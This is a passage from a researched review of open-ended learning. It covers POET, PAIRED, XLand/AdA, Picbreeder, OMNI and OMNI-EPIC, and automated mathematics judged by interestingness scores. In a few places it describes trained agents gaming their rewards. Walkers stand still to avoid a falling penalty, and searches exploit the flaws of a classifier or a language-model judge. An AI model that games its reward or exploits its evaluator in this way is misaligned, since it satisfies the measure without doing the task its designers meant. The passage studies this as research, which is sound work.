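The experimenters took five courses that POET had solved and trained new walkers from scratch on each, using the same evolution strategies. The best of five attempts scored between 13.6 and 39.6, depending on the course. The walkers typically went up to a dangerous obstacle and stood still until time ran out, because they lose 100 points for falling and almost none for standing still. This is deception in Lehman and Stanley's sense, and the designers' penalty for falling helped create it.

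A gradual curriculum was a stronger baseline. It started with flat ground and raised randomly chosen features one mutation step at a time until the course matched one that POET had solved. The walker moved to the next stage when it scored 200. The experimenters graded the target courses by how many of three conditions they met: stumps of at least 2.4, gaps of at least 6.0 and roughness of at least 4.5. The maximum values in "Hardcore", an existing benchmark for this walker, are 2.0, 3.0 and 1.0. The curriculum often succeeded on courses that met one condition but failed on those that met two or all three.

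POET had an advantage in both comparisons, because the experimenters chose the targets from courses it had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET isn't guaranteed to reach a target somebody else has chosen. They gave the curriculum as much computation as POET had spent on the target and its line of ancestors, which is less than POET spent on the whole run. The curriculum also never made a course easier or tried a different kind of obstacle, so a good human coach might have done better.

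### Enhanced POET

POET eventually runs out of new courses because it has only a few kinds of obstacle, each with a maximum size. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced these obstacles with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Mutations add neurons and connections to this network. Early networks produce flat or sloping ground, and later ones produce jagged landscapes that nobody specified. In principle, a large enough network can produce any ground profile.

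These landscapes have no "stump height" to compare, so Enhanced POET instead measures novelty by comparing how the agents rank on each course. It tests all current and archived agents on a course, treats all very low scores as equal and all very high scores as equal, and converts the results to ranks between −0.5 and 0.5. The distance between two courses is the distance between their lists of ranks.

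Suppose there are three agents, and the third walks with one leg raised. This wastes energy on flat ground but helps it over stumps.

| Course | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Distance from flat course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | – |
| Slightly rough | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| High stumps | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.41 |

The measure treats the rough course and the flat one as the same, although they look different, because the same agents do well on both. On the original kind of course, it produced as much variety as the hand-designed measure but required 82% more computation.

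Wang and colleagues describe the measure as completely independent of domain-specific information. It needs no description of the terrain, but it ranks agents by their walking scores. The reward formula therefore now determines which courses count as different, as well as which agents count as good. If agents earned points for jumping high instead of moving forward, their ranks on the same courses might change.

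Wang and colleagues measure progress by counting the new courses that a run creates and solves. A course counts only if it is neither too easy nor too hard when judged against every agent the run has produced so far, and if an agent later solves it. For the original POET, this count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. For Enhanced POET, it was still rising at 60,000 iterations, which took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Growth slowed slightly after 30,000 iterations, which they attribute to harder courses needing more training.

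They also repeated the comparison with other methods on 15 courses from early, middle and late stages of five runs. As before, POET had already solved all of the courses. Training from scratch with either evolution strategies or PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, solved none of the late ones. A curriculum that gradually turned flat ground into the target course also did significantly worse than POET on the late courses.

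POET's agents are specialists. Most did badly on courses that appeared much later than their own, and many also failed on earlier ones. Wang and colleagues expect that even Enhanced POET will eventually stop finding new courses that its walker can physically cross. They attribute this limit to the obstacle courses and call the algorithm "arguably unbounded".

### Choosing environments by regret

The limits of 50 and 300 suit this walker and this reward, and someone would have to choose new ones for a different problem. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, criticise POET for relying on a hand-chosen threshold and for wasting computation on environments it then discards. Their method, PAIRED, trains three neural networks together. One builds a maze by placing the walls, the start and the goal. The other two,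 the protagonist and the antagonist, try to solve it. The difference between their scores is an estimate of the protagonist's regret, which is how much better it could have done:

$$\text{regret} = U(\text{antagonist}) - U(\text{protagonist})$$

The builder and the antagonist are trained to increase this number and the protagonist to reduce it. Suppose a faster solution earns a higher score:

| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
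|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Short maze | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Long maze | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The builder gains nothing from impossible mazes or from ones that both agents can solve. It gains most from the easiest maze that only the antagonist can solve. Once the protagonist has learned that maze, the builder must find a harder one, so nobody has to set a pass mark. But the antagonist only approximates the best possible agent, so a solvable maze also has a regret of zero if neither agent can solve it.

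Dennis and colleagues tested the trained protagonists on mazes that people had designed. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 40% of trials. Agents trained against a builder that only tried to make them fail succeeded in 10%, and agents trained with randomly placed walls never succeeded. In a harder maze, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the other two groups never did. The paper also compares PAIRED with an approximation of POET during training, but the approximation left out POET's pass marks and novelty ranking, so it is unclear whether regret works better than POET's own rule.

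### XLand and AdA

PAIRED's builder could move the goal, but the task was always to reach it. DeepMind's XLand also varies what the agent has to do. Its 3D worlds contain cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*). Goals are statements built from a few relations, mainly "near", "on", "see" and "hold", joined by "and", "or" and "not". An agent gets a reward of 1 for each step in which its statement is true. If one agent's goal is to see the other, and the other's is not to be seen, the game is hide-and-seek.

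In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team extended XLand with rules that transform objects. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. A game can hide these rules, so the agent has to experiment to discover them. This version of XLand allows more than $10^{40}$ tasks. The team combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games in advance to make a pool of 25 billion tasks for training the agent AdA.

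Most randomly chosen tasks were too hard or too easy to be useful. The team kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret, and replaced the lowest-scoring one whenever a new task scored higher. This worked much better than choosing tasks at random. AdA also did better with the pool of 25 billion tasks than with one of 200 million, especially when its network was large.

On 30 new tasks written by people, AdA improved over repeated attempts about as quickly as human players did. But people could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, and AdA could not. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, the team notes, so even billions of tasks can give an agent almost no practice with them.

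Hughes and colleagues attribute AdA's plateau after about a month to both the limited richness of its tasks and the size of its network. They think that AdA would almost certainly stop being open-ended with ten times more computation, and that POET will plateau once its agents can cross every possible terrain. They infer this from the published results and did not measure how well an observer could predict either system, which their own definition of open-endedness would require.

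### Letting a model watch the agents

A pass mark or a regret estimate reduces an agent's behaviour to a number, which can hide how close the agent is to succeeding. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, July 2026) uses a model that can process video to choose tasks for agents that control a small army in the strategy game *StarCraft II*. After the agents have trained on one battle, the model receives a few seconds of recorded play, their win rate and a list of earlier battles, and picks the next battle.

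In one case the agents had never won, but the video showed them gaining a clear advantage in numbers before losing to the last enemy. The model chose the same battle again, and the agents' win rate rose to about 80%.

Pantè and colleagues then trained the agents further on three battles that were not in any curriculum. The table gives the agents' final win rates, averaged over five runs.

| How earlier battles were chosen | 10 marines against 11 | 3 stalkers against 4 zealots | 3 stalkers and 5 zealots on each side |
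|---|---|---|---|
| Model with video | 53% | 84% | 76% |
| Same model without video | 51% | 0% | 21% |
| At random | 49% | 0% | 59% |
| Numerical score (better of two) | 4% | 0% | 3% |
| No earlier battles | 40% | 4% | 16% |

The numerical scores, which come from the same family of methods as AdA's archive, kept selecting a few unhelpful battles. Video made a large difference in the second battle. Random choice came fairly close in the other two, so most of the evidence that the model is a good teacher comes from one battle.

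The model also had a lot of help. Its prompt listed 12 maps and ten difficulty levels, explained the strengths of each type of soldier and gave examples of steps that would be too large or too small. It also included thresholds similar to POET's pass marks, but written in English: the model was to raise the difficulty or change the map when the win rate was above about 70%, and to lower the difficulty or change the map when it was below about 30%. Another instruction was not to repeat a battle, so the model's successful choice in the example above went against the prompt. A few such examples can't show whether it recognised a promising strategy or just failed to follow the rule.

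### Does a richer space remove human input?

| System | Possible environments | What earns reward | How the system selects environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| POET | Five features with maximum sizes | Walking forward without falling | Scores from 50 to 300, then novelty |
| Enhanced POET | Any ground profile the network can draw | Walking forward without falling | Pass marks, then differences in agents' ranks |
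| PAIRED's mazes | Positions of walls, start and goal | Reaching the goal | Regret |
| AdA | Worlds and games in XLand's grammar | Making a statement true | Estimated regret |
| Pantè and colleagues | 12 maps at ten difficulties | Doing well in battle | A video model with written instructions |

People wrote the second and third columns in every case, but they wrote far less for each task than a designer who sets tasks one by one. Nobody drew Enhanced POET's landscapes, and 25 billion games are too many for anyone to read. In that sense, a richer space reduces human input.

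The number of tasks is a poor measure of an agent's freedom, though. All of XLand's $10^{40}$ tasks concern the relative positions of players and coloured objects, so none involves, for example, writing a sentence. A larger space also makes the selection criterion matter more. AdA needed a filter because most tasks in its pool were unhelpful, and Enhanced POET needed a new measure of novelty once its courses could take any shape. Some of the designers' work therefore moves from specifying the world to specifying the rule for choosing among worlds.

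Researchers also had to expand the range of environments these systems could produce. When POET ran out of new courses, they gave it a new way to generate terrain. When DeepMind wanted tasks that required experiments, it added rules for transforming objects. Later systems write environments as code, which could lead to a space that can express any possible learning environment. Jeff Clune, one of POET's designers, calls such a space "Darwin complete". A system that searched it would still need some way to choose which environments to keep.

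Wang and colleagues suggest that a future version of POET could also vary the reward from one course to the next. POET would soon reject a reward for standing still, because every agent would find it easy. But it might accept a reward for touching the ground with the left foot on every seventh step, which would be difficult at first but possible to learn. POET would then train agents to do this even if no one had a use for it.

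## Picbreeder and OMNI: from human taste to a language model's judgment of interest

POET can check whether a course is new and whether an agent can learn it, but not whether it is worth learning. Picbreeder, the image-breeding website that Stanley and Lehman use as an example of progress without a goal, left that judgment to its visitors. Researchers later used an image classifier, and then language models, to make the judgment instead.

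### Breeding pictures by taste

A visitor to Picbreeder saw 15 images and clicked on the ones they liked. The site mutated and combined these to make 15 more, and the visitor could repeat this as long as they wanted before publishing a result. Anyone could then "branch" a published image, which meant continuing to breed from it.

A small neural network generated each image by taking the position of a point and its distance from the centre, and returning the brightness of that point. Picbreeder evolved these networks with NEAT, the method used in Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments. Including the distance from the centre made symmetrical patterns more likely, and people tend to find these appealing, so some human taste was built into the images before anyone clicked on them.

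*Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) reports that the site held more than 7,500 images three years after it opened in August 2007. Visitors had branched 88% of them from other images. The average image had gone through 20 generations in its own session and 151 counting its ancestors, far more than one person would normally sit through.

Visitors could also rate images. Top-rated images had about four times as many top-rated children as the average image, but most top-rated images came from parents that were not top-rated. If the site had kept only its top-rated images, it would have lost the parents of most of them.

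Nobody gave Picbreeder an overall goal, but human taste determined which images were selected, since somebody had to like an image enough to breed from it or publish it. The ten most active users, about 2% of those registered, had much more influence than the rest and published over half of the top-rated images.

### Turning the pictures into targets

*On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) tested whether an automatic search could find six of these images again. The search kept Picbreeder's networks and mutations but replaced the visitor with a fitness function that measured how closely an image matched the target. Each generation had 150 images instead of 15, and a run could last 30,000 generations.

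| Target | Successful runs (of 20) | Average generations in successful runs | Generations on Picbreeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 3,774 | 1 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 |

Even the successful runs produced networks that used an average of 26 connections to draw the crescent, while the original had seven. Woolley and Stanley explain that the search improved the match one small piece at a time and added structure for each piece.

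The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Visitors kept these images because they liked them as they were, but a search that rewards resemblance to a skull would discard them. Woolley and Stanley argue that a less crude measure of resemblance than the fitness function would have penalised these stepping stones even more.

This explains why the search failed, but the comparison with the visitors is still unfair. Picbreeder's visitors only had to find something they liked, while the search had to reproduce images that Woolley and Stanley chose after people had found them. Woolley and Stanley concede that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again on purpose. A search with a target can also succeed. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) point out that gradient descent, which repeatedly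 adjusts a network's connections to reduce its error, works well on Picbreeder images if the network's structure is fixed in advance.

### A classifier in place of the visitor

It is fairer to ask a computer to find any images that people would recognise. Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune tried this in 2015 with the first "Innovation Engine", which combined an evolutionary search with a neural network that judged the results. Lehman, Risi and Clune explain how it worked in *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*. The search used MAP-Elites with 1,000 cells, one for each type of object that an image classifier had learned to recognise from labelled photographs. An image's score in a cell was the classifier's confidence that it showed that type of object.

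Suppose the best banana so far has a confidence of 0.4, and a mutated starfish happens to get 0.5 for "banana". The starfish then replaces the earlier image in the banana cell, although nobody planned this. In this way, any image can become a stepping stone to any of the 1,000 types. Many of the results looked like creative drawings of real objects, and a competitive university art show accepted the work and gave it an award.

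The researchers didn't have to write a behaviour description, because the classifier supplied one. But people had chosen the classifier's 1,000 categories and labelled its training photographs. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that the system's criteria for what is interesting are fixed, so it can't add a category when it produces something new.

A search can also exploit the classifier's mistakes. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, showed that classifiers confidently label images that people can't recognise at all. Nautilus magazine reports a confidence of at least 99.6% for one such image.

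Lehman and colleagues used the same approach to evolve 3D objects, and had the classifier judge each object from six angles. Some of the results contained several bananas or matchsticks, because the extra copies raised the classifier's confidence. In an online survey, 23 people generally agreed with the classifier about which of three objects looked most like a named thing. But the survey covered only types of object on which the search had done well, and it measured resemblance rather than interest.

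### OMNI's argument and algorithm

In *OMNI* ("open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness"), Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) proposed using a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. Their argument starts with agents that choose tasks by learning progress. In a kitchen, such an agent could go on forever learning slightly different ways to arrange the cutlery. Each arrangement is learnable, so learning progress alone can't rule these tasks out.

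Zhang and colleagues expect agents to exploit any formula for novelty or diversity that researchers might add. They cite Goodhart's law, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Two examples are the robots that left Lehman and Stanley's maze and the agent that kept crossing between two rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

People can often tell that a task is boring without being able to define "boring". They have also written a great deal about what interests and bores them, and language models learn from this writing. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask a language model which tasks people would find interesting, and call it a "model of interestingness". The algorithm repeats four steps:

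1. It tests the agent on each task and keeps two running averages of its success rate, one of which responds more slowly to new results.
2. It takes the absolute difference between these averages as the learning progress $L_i$ on task $i$. Tasks that the agent is forgetting therefore count as well as tasks that it is getting better at. (Before this step, it adjusts the averages for what random actions would achieve and gives extra weight to changes at low success rates.)
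3. It gives the language model a description of the world, the tasks the agent already does well and the tasks to judge, along with examples of how to choose.
4. It multiplies the weight of each task that the model finds dull by 0.001, and then scales the weights so that they add up to 1.

If the weights are simply proportional to learning progress, the probability of practising task $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{m_i L_i}{\sum_j m_j L_j},$$

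where $m_i$ is 1 for an interesting task and 0.001 for a dull one. Suppose the agent's learning progress is 0.1 on making a pickaxe and 0.2 on each of nine tasks from "collect 2 wood" to "collect 10 wood". Without the language model, it would practise making the pickaxe about 5% of the time. If the model judges the other nine tasks dull, this rises to 98%.

A language model's judgment is also a measure, so Goodhart's law should apply to it. Zhang and colleagues accept this and expect any judge to show flaws once something is optimised to satisfy it. They suggest correcting the judge with further human feedback as often as necessary, so people would have to keep supplying the selection criterion.

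### What the OMNI experiments tested

The main experiment used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of *Minecraft*. Zhang and colleagues removed the survival elements and counted the 15 remaining tasks as interesting. They added 90 dull tasks, such as "collect 5 wood", and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. GPT-3 judged which tasks were interesting. In a second experiment, GPT-4 judged tasks in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent follows up to five instructions in a row, such as going to an object and then picking it up.

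The table gives medians over ten runs. A task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time.

| | Uniform sampling | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and dull tasks (of 105) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks only (of 15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI (of 1,364) | 1 | 4 | 8 |

In Crafter, OMNI's agents also learned more of the dull tasks, even though they rarely practised them. An agent that is good at collecting wood can presumably collect it five times. OMNI's advantage therefore doesn't depend on counting only the tasks the researchers considered interesting.

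The result depends on how the researchers built the test. They decided which tasks were dull, and their prompt included examples of choosing between tasks, so the result shows that GPT-3 could apply a distinction they already had in mind. In the main Crafter test, a line of code that skipped every task with a number in it would probably have worked equally well.

Such a rule would have failed in two other versions of the test. In one, each dull task combined two interesting ones, and in the other, the dull tasks were interesting ones reworded, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". OMNI again did better than learning progress alone, so a language model can spot several kinds of redundancy without a new rule for each. But a task can be dull without being redundant, and none of the three versions included a task that was new, learnable and pointless, such as touching the ground with the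 left foot on every seventh step.

Zhang and colleagues also tried OMNI in a simulated kitchen with an unlimited number of possible tasks. GPT-4 invented the tasks and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. When the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato, GPT-4 suggested picking up the knife, slicing the potato and finding the coffee machine. The agent learned 13 tasks, this time with a success rate above 60%. With randomly generated tasks, it learned two when it chose among them by learning progress and none when it chose uniformly at random.

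The random tasks were often much harder, though. One involved picking up and breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink and slicing bread. GPT-4 may have helped mainly by suggesting tasks that were easy enough. The experimenters also tested each agent only on tasks it had sampled, so the three totals come from different sets of tasks.

None of these experiments shows how vulnerable the judge is to Goodhart's law. The agent was rewarded for completing tasks, and no part of the system was trained to propose tasks that the judge would label interesting. The Innovation Engine was a harder test of its classifier, because the search selected images that the classifier labeled with high confidence.

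### OMNI-EPIC: writing the world as well as the task

OMNI's agents still lived in worlds that people had built. In Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, a language model also writes the environment and the reward as computer code. The system keeps an archive of tasks, which starts with three descriptions written by the researchers, and adds to it as follows:

1. It picks a task from the archive at random and finds the most similar ones, including tasks that agents failed to learn. A language model reads these and proposes a new task that should be both learnable and interesting.
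2. A language model writes Python code for the world, the reward, the end of an episode and a separate check for success. If the code doesn't run, the model gets up to five attempts to fix it.
3. A second judge compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interesting enough. This judge is needed because the model that proposes tasks sees only a small part of the archive.
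4. A simulated robot with six possible actions trains on the task. It starts from the policy for the most similar task that an agent has already learned.
5. If the robot passes the success check, the task joins the archive. If not, the language model can revise the task a limited number of times before the system records it as failed.

The separate success check matters because a reward that helps an agent learn is a poor test of whether it has succeeded. A robot learning to run forward might earn rewards for its speed and for moving its joints naturally, while the check only measures whether it has gone far enough.

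In one of five runs with training, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the second judge rejected one. After the robot had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with both, which the robot also learned to cross. When the robot couldn't push a box onto a moving platform, later tasks with platforms left out the pushing.

Faldor and colleagues also ran the system for 200 iterations without training any robots, assuming that every task could be learned. The generated tasks included levers, buttons and moving platforms, although nothing moved in the three starting tasks. This run shows how varied the proposals were, but not whether an agent could have learned them.

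To measure variety, the researchers placed each task on a map and counted the cells the tasks occupied. The full system covered significantly more cells than a version without the archive and one without any request for interesting tasks. It also did better on a modified version of Enhanced POET's count of new courses created and solved. The modified count includes only tasks that a language model rates as interesting, so it favours a system that uses a language model to look for such tasks. The map is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a judgment of interest.

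Fifty people assessed whether the robot had completed its task, and they agreed with the automatic success check 72.7% of the time. This figure does not measure whether people would agree with the judge of interest. The second judge rejected only one proposal in that run, but the reason is unclear. The proposals may have been good, or the two models may apply similar standards of interest.

### Escape from specification, or human preference in bulk?

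People wrote only OMNI-EPIC's three starting tasks before training started, so the rest are not designer-specified. Nobody at the laboratory decided that a robot should cross a rainbow-coloured bridge with gaps and moving segments, or wrote the reward for crossing it. The choice of task also depends on what the robot has already learned, which a list written in advance can't take into account. Learning one's taste from other people doesn't seem to rule out choosing one's own goals, since children do both.

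Yet the language model is a useful judge only because it reproduces human preferences. The people whose writing trained it did not mean to set tasks for robots, but what they found interesting still affects which tasks a robot gets. The researchers also add their own preferences in the prompt. In OMNI's prompt, the agent's goal is to learn as many "interestingly different" skills as possible, and OMNI-EPIC's second judge checks for qualities such as novelty, surprise and worth.

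OMNI-EPIC therefore doesn't need designers to write individual tasks, but it depends more on human preferences than POET does. Those preferences are also harder to inspect than POET's pass marks, which anyone can read and change, because nobody can list everything a language model has learned about what is worth doing.

The case that OMNI-EPIC escapes human taste would be stronger if its language model could recognise something worthwhile that people had never written about. Faldor and colleagues think this may be possible as the archive fills with discoveries, but leave it for future research. They searched online for the environments OMNI-EPIC had created and didn't find them. This suggests the environments are new, but they could still reflect a familiar idea of what is interesting.

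### Language models as Picbreeder's visitors

Researchers have also compared models' judgments of which theorems are interesting with people's, and have used image models to judge artificial life. Picbreeder allows an unusually direct comparison because its archive records what people chose when nobody gave them a goal. Earle and colleagues rebuilt the site and replaced its visitors with language models that can process images.

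The models, mostly Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose which images to branch, bred from them for 20 generations, and published and titled one. They also rated one another's images. The experimenters set the length of each session because the models had at first published quickly and stopped. They ran each version six times, with 2,000 sessions per run.

The first column of results below estimates how well the images depict 1,824 everyday things. The next two columns measure how varied the images are, based on their appearance and on captions a model wrote for them. Higher numbers are better.

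| Who chose the images | Everyday things | Visual variety | Variety of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| One model | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| One model, with 25% random actions | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| One model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

Without added randomness or personalities, the model produced more recognisable images than random choice did, but they were hardly more varied. The archives contained dozens of near-copies of the same shapes, especially foxes and fishbones. The model also kept branching from the same few images, and adding random actions during breeding did little to change this.

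People seemed to make larger leaps. One human line of descent went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. A model also arrived at a car, but through an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament. This is a single pair of examples, but it fits Molinaro and colleagues' finding that some models in their potion game kept making potions they had already solved.

Earle and colleagues tested whether the sameness came from a lack of memory. When the model saw only the current images, it published many duplicates. Also showing it the previous step helped a lot, but showing it the last ten steps made the archive less varied again, and several runs filled up with almost photographic views of soft-drink cans from above. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Zhang and colleagues had expected systems like OMNI to improve as language models did. This comparison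 covers only two models, so it can't show a trend.

Giving the model different personalities worked better. A language model wrote up to 1,000 short personality descriptions, and each session used one. With only ten, the model tended to keep to one kind of image for each personality. When given one that favored the dry red of terracotta, it published many almost identical red squares. With 1,000, the 100 images on offer were less likely to include earlier work from the same personality, so the model was more likely to have to start from another personality's image, much as Picbreeder's visitors started from each other's.

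The archive from 1,000 personalities was slightly more varied than the human one by the caption-based measure. But 10–20% of it consisted of noisy, mostly grey patterns with no recognisable subject. Earle and colleagues compare these to images that fool classifiers, and suggest that a model might describe the same pattern differently each time. They want people to judge the images in future studies, because so far they have relied on these measures and their own impressions.

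## Automated mathematics: measuring which theorems people find interesting

Mathematicians leave a record of the theorems they value when they name them, put them on lists or single them out at the start of a paper. No comparable record exists for kitchen tasks, so OMNI's designers could not easily check whether a language model's choices of interesting tasks matched people's. Theorems in a computer-checked library also have explicit statements, complete proofs and a known set of earlier results that each proof uses, so researchers can measure what the valued theorems have in common.

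### AM and its critics

Attempts to automate this judgment are much older than language models. Lenat's Stanford doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), described a program that invented mathematical concepts without being given a problem to solve. Lenat chose mathematics because he wanted a field of science whose activities have no specific goal.

AM started with 115 simple concepts, such as "equality" and "delete". Each had about 25 slots, mostly blank, for things like its definition, examples, generalisations and worth. Lenat wrote 250 rules of thumb for choosing which blank to fill next, filling it, and estimating how interesting a concept was. AM kept a list of possible tasks with reasons for each, and always did the one with the best reasons. It discarded concepts that its rules scored as dull and filed mildly interesting ones under an existing concept. Very interesting ones got blank slots of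 their own, which created more tasks.

According to one rule, if ten times as many examples fail a test as pass it, a weaker version of the test might be more interesting. AM found very few pairs of equal sets, so it created a weaker test, "has the same length as". This was a first step towards numbers, since {a, b} and {c, d} have nothing in common except that each has two members. Another rule was to look at whatever gives a function an extreme value. Applied to the number of divisors, this rule picks out the primes, which have only two, and numbers like 12, which has six, more than any smaller number.

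Lenat reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that his program AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts and theorems in one hour. It conjectured that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, though it had no means of proving this. Lenat conceded that AM on its own found no mathematics that was new to humanity.

It is hard to say how much of this was AM's work and how much was Lenat's. Lenat suggests collecting such rules by working backwards from known discoveries, and introduces the rule about extreme values by asking how someone might have arrived at the primes. A rule found that way is likely to lead back to the primes. But AM kept working when Lenat altered it in various ways, and it was almost as productive after he added a couple of dozen concepts from geometry, which suggests that the rules were useful beyond the discoveries they came from.

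Ritchie and Hanna (1984) objected that AM's techniques were somewhat obscure, however impressive its performance. They used AM as an example of a wider problem in AI, which is that researchers can't build on a program if its theoretical content is unclear.

In the same issue of the journal, Lenat and John Seely Brown gave their own explanation in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*. AM stored its concepts as short Lisp programs and made new ones by editing them. Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small edit to a short definition often produced another meaningful concept. Lenat's choice of Lisp therefore gave AM many worthwhile concepts to find, whereas the same edits in most other languages would have produced mainly nonsense.

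Lenat also interpreted the results. AM's definitions were built out of sets, and a person had to recognise that one of them corresponded to the natural numbers. Lenat writes that whether a new concept is worthwhile "can only be judged in hindsight".

### Learning what to count as interesting

Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, searched for a better score of interest instead of using hand-written ones. In their environment, FERMAT, an agent starts with a few concepts and can define new ones, make conjectures, and send the conjectures to an automatic prover. For example, the agent can take the relation "$y$ is $x$ times $z$" and, in one action, turn it into "there is some $z$ for which $y$ is $x$ times $z$", which means $x$ divides $y$.

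Nearly all such actions lead to dull mathematics, so the agent uses a short program $\mathcal{I}$ to score how interesting each new concept is and to decide what to develop next. A language model repeatedly rewrites the programs that have worked best, and from time to time it extracts useful pieces of them for later programs to reuse. The search looks for

$$\mathcal{I}^* = \arg\max_{\mathcal{I}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_{\mathcal{E}}(S_t, a_t)\Big],$$

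where $S_t$ is the body of mathematics so far, $a_t$ is the agent's action, and $R_{\mathcal{E}}$ is 1 if the action produces a concept on a list $\mathcal{E}$ of well-known concepts and 0 otherwise. The evolved programs led to significantly more of these concepts than hand-written measures did, in both elementary number theory and the study of finite fields.

The agent's interestingness score is an intrinsic reward, but the search selects that score using an extrinsic reward. As in *MLREF*, people still write the fitness function, which here is a list of concepts that mathematicians already value. A program would get a point for leading the agent to "prime number" but nothing for leading it to an equally useful concept that nobody had thought of.

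### Comparing scores with what mathematicians choose

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tested scores of interest against mathematicians' own choices. The main data come from Mathlib, a library of mathematics in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every proof. Gangloff took 237,115 theorems that people had written by hand and used three records of which ones mathematicians had singled out:

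- **Marked:** 3,205 theorems that contributors had put among the "main results" of a file.
- **Listed:** theorems on any of four lists, including 100 famous theorems and the topics of an undergraduate course.
- **Named:** 1,684 theorems whose documentation gives them a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem".

These records hardly overlap. Of the theorems in at least one of any two records, only 3–10% are in both.

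Gangloff then measured features of each theorem that are available as soon as someone has proved it. They include the lengths of the statement and the proof, the length of the longest chain of earlier results that the theorem depends on, the mixture of subfields that the proof draws on, and how improbable the statement is according to a language model. A statistical model learned a weight for each feature, and a theorem's score is the weighted sum. For comparison, a language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, rated each theorem from 0 (a routine lemma) to 9 (a landmark). Gangloff hid the theorems' names from it because a name like "Fermat" would give away a famous result.

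The measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random singled-out theorem above a random other theorem from the same subfield. Guessing would give 0.5. Suppose two singled-out theorems score 9 and 4, and three others score 7, 3 and 2. The 9 is higher than all three and the 4 is higher than two, so the score ranks five of the six pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.83.

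| What ranks the theorems | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof divided by length of statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| How much later theorems use it | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All features available once proved | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and language model together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

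No single feature does as well as the combination. For example, many systems score a theorem by how long its proof is compared with its statement. This can give a routine calculation with a long proof a higher score than Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes, which takes a few lines to prove.

The features' lead over the language model is partly unfair, because the features include information about the proof. When Gangloff gave the model the proofs of about 24,000 theorems, it matched the features on marked and named theorems and outperformed them on listed ones. Gangloff attributes the model's advantage on listed theorems to its information about which results mathematicians teach and survey, which no measurement of a proof can reveal.

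When Gangloff added a theorem's later use to the other features, the three scores barely changed (by 0.000, +0.003 and −0.001). This is encouraging for people building agents that explore mathematics, because such an agent has to judge a theorem before anyone has used it.

Such an agent could use these scores to filter out much of the dull material, but it couldn't pick out the main results from the scores alone. An AUROC of 0.783 means that, on average, a marked theorem ranks below about 22% of the unmarked ones in its subfield. Since only about one theorem in 74 is marked, a marked theorem in a subfield of 10,000 would have, on average, about 2,100 unmarked ones ranked above it.

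### How much of the taste is shared

Gangloff also fitted one set of weights to all three records at once. On marked theorems, these shared weights have an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.783 for weights fitted to that record. Measured from the 0.5 that guessing would give, they keep

$$\frac{0.758 - 0.5}{0.783 - 0.5} = 91\%$$

of the signal. The figure is 99% for listed theorems and 98% for named ones. The shared weights raise the score of a theorem that has a long proof for its statement, rests on a deep chain of results from several subfields, and differs from earlier results. Anyone can read these weights, unlike the preferences inside OMNI-EPIC's language model.

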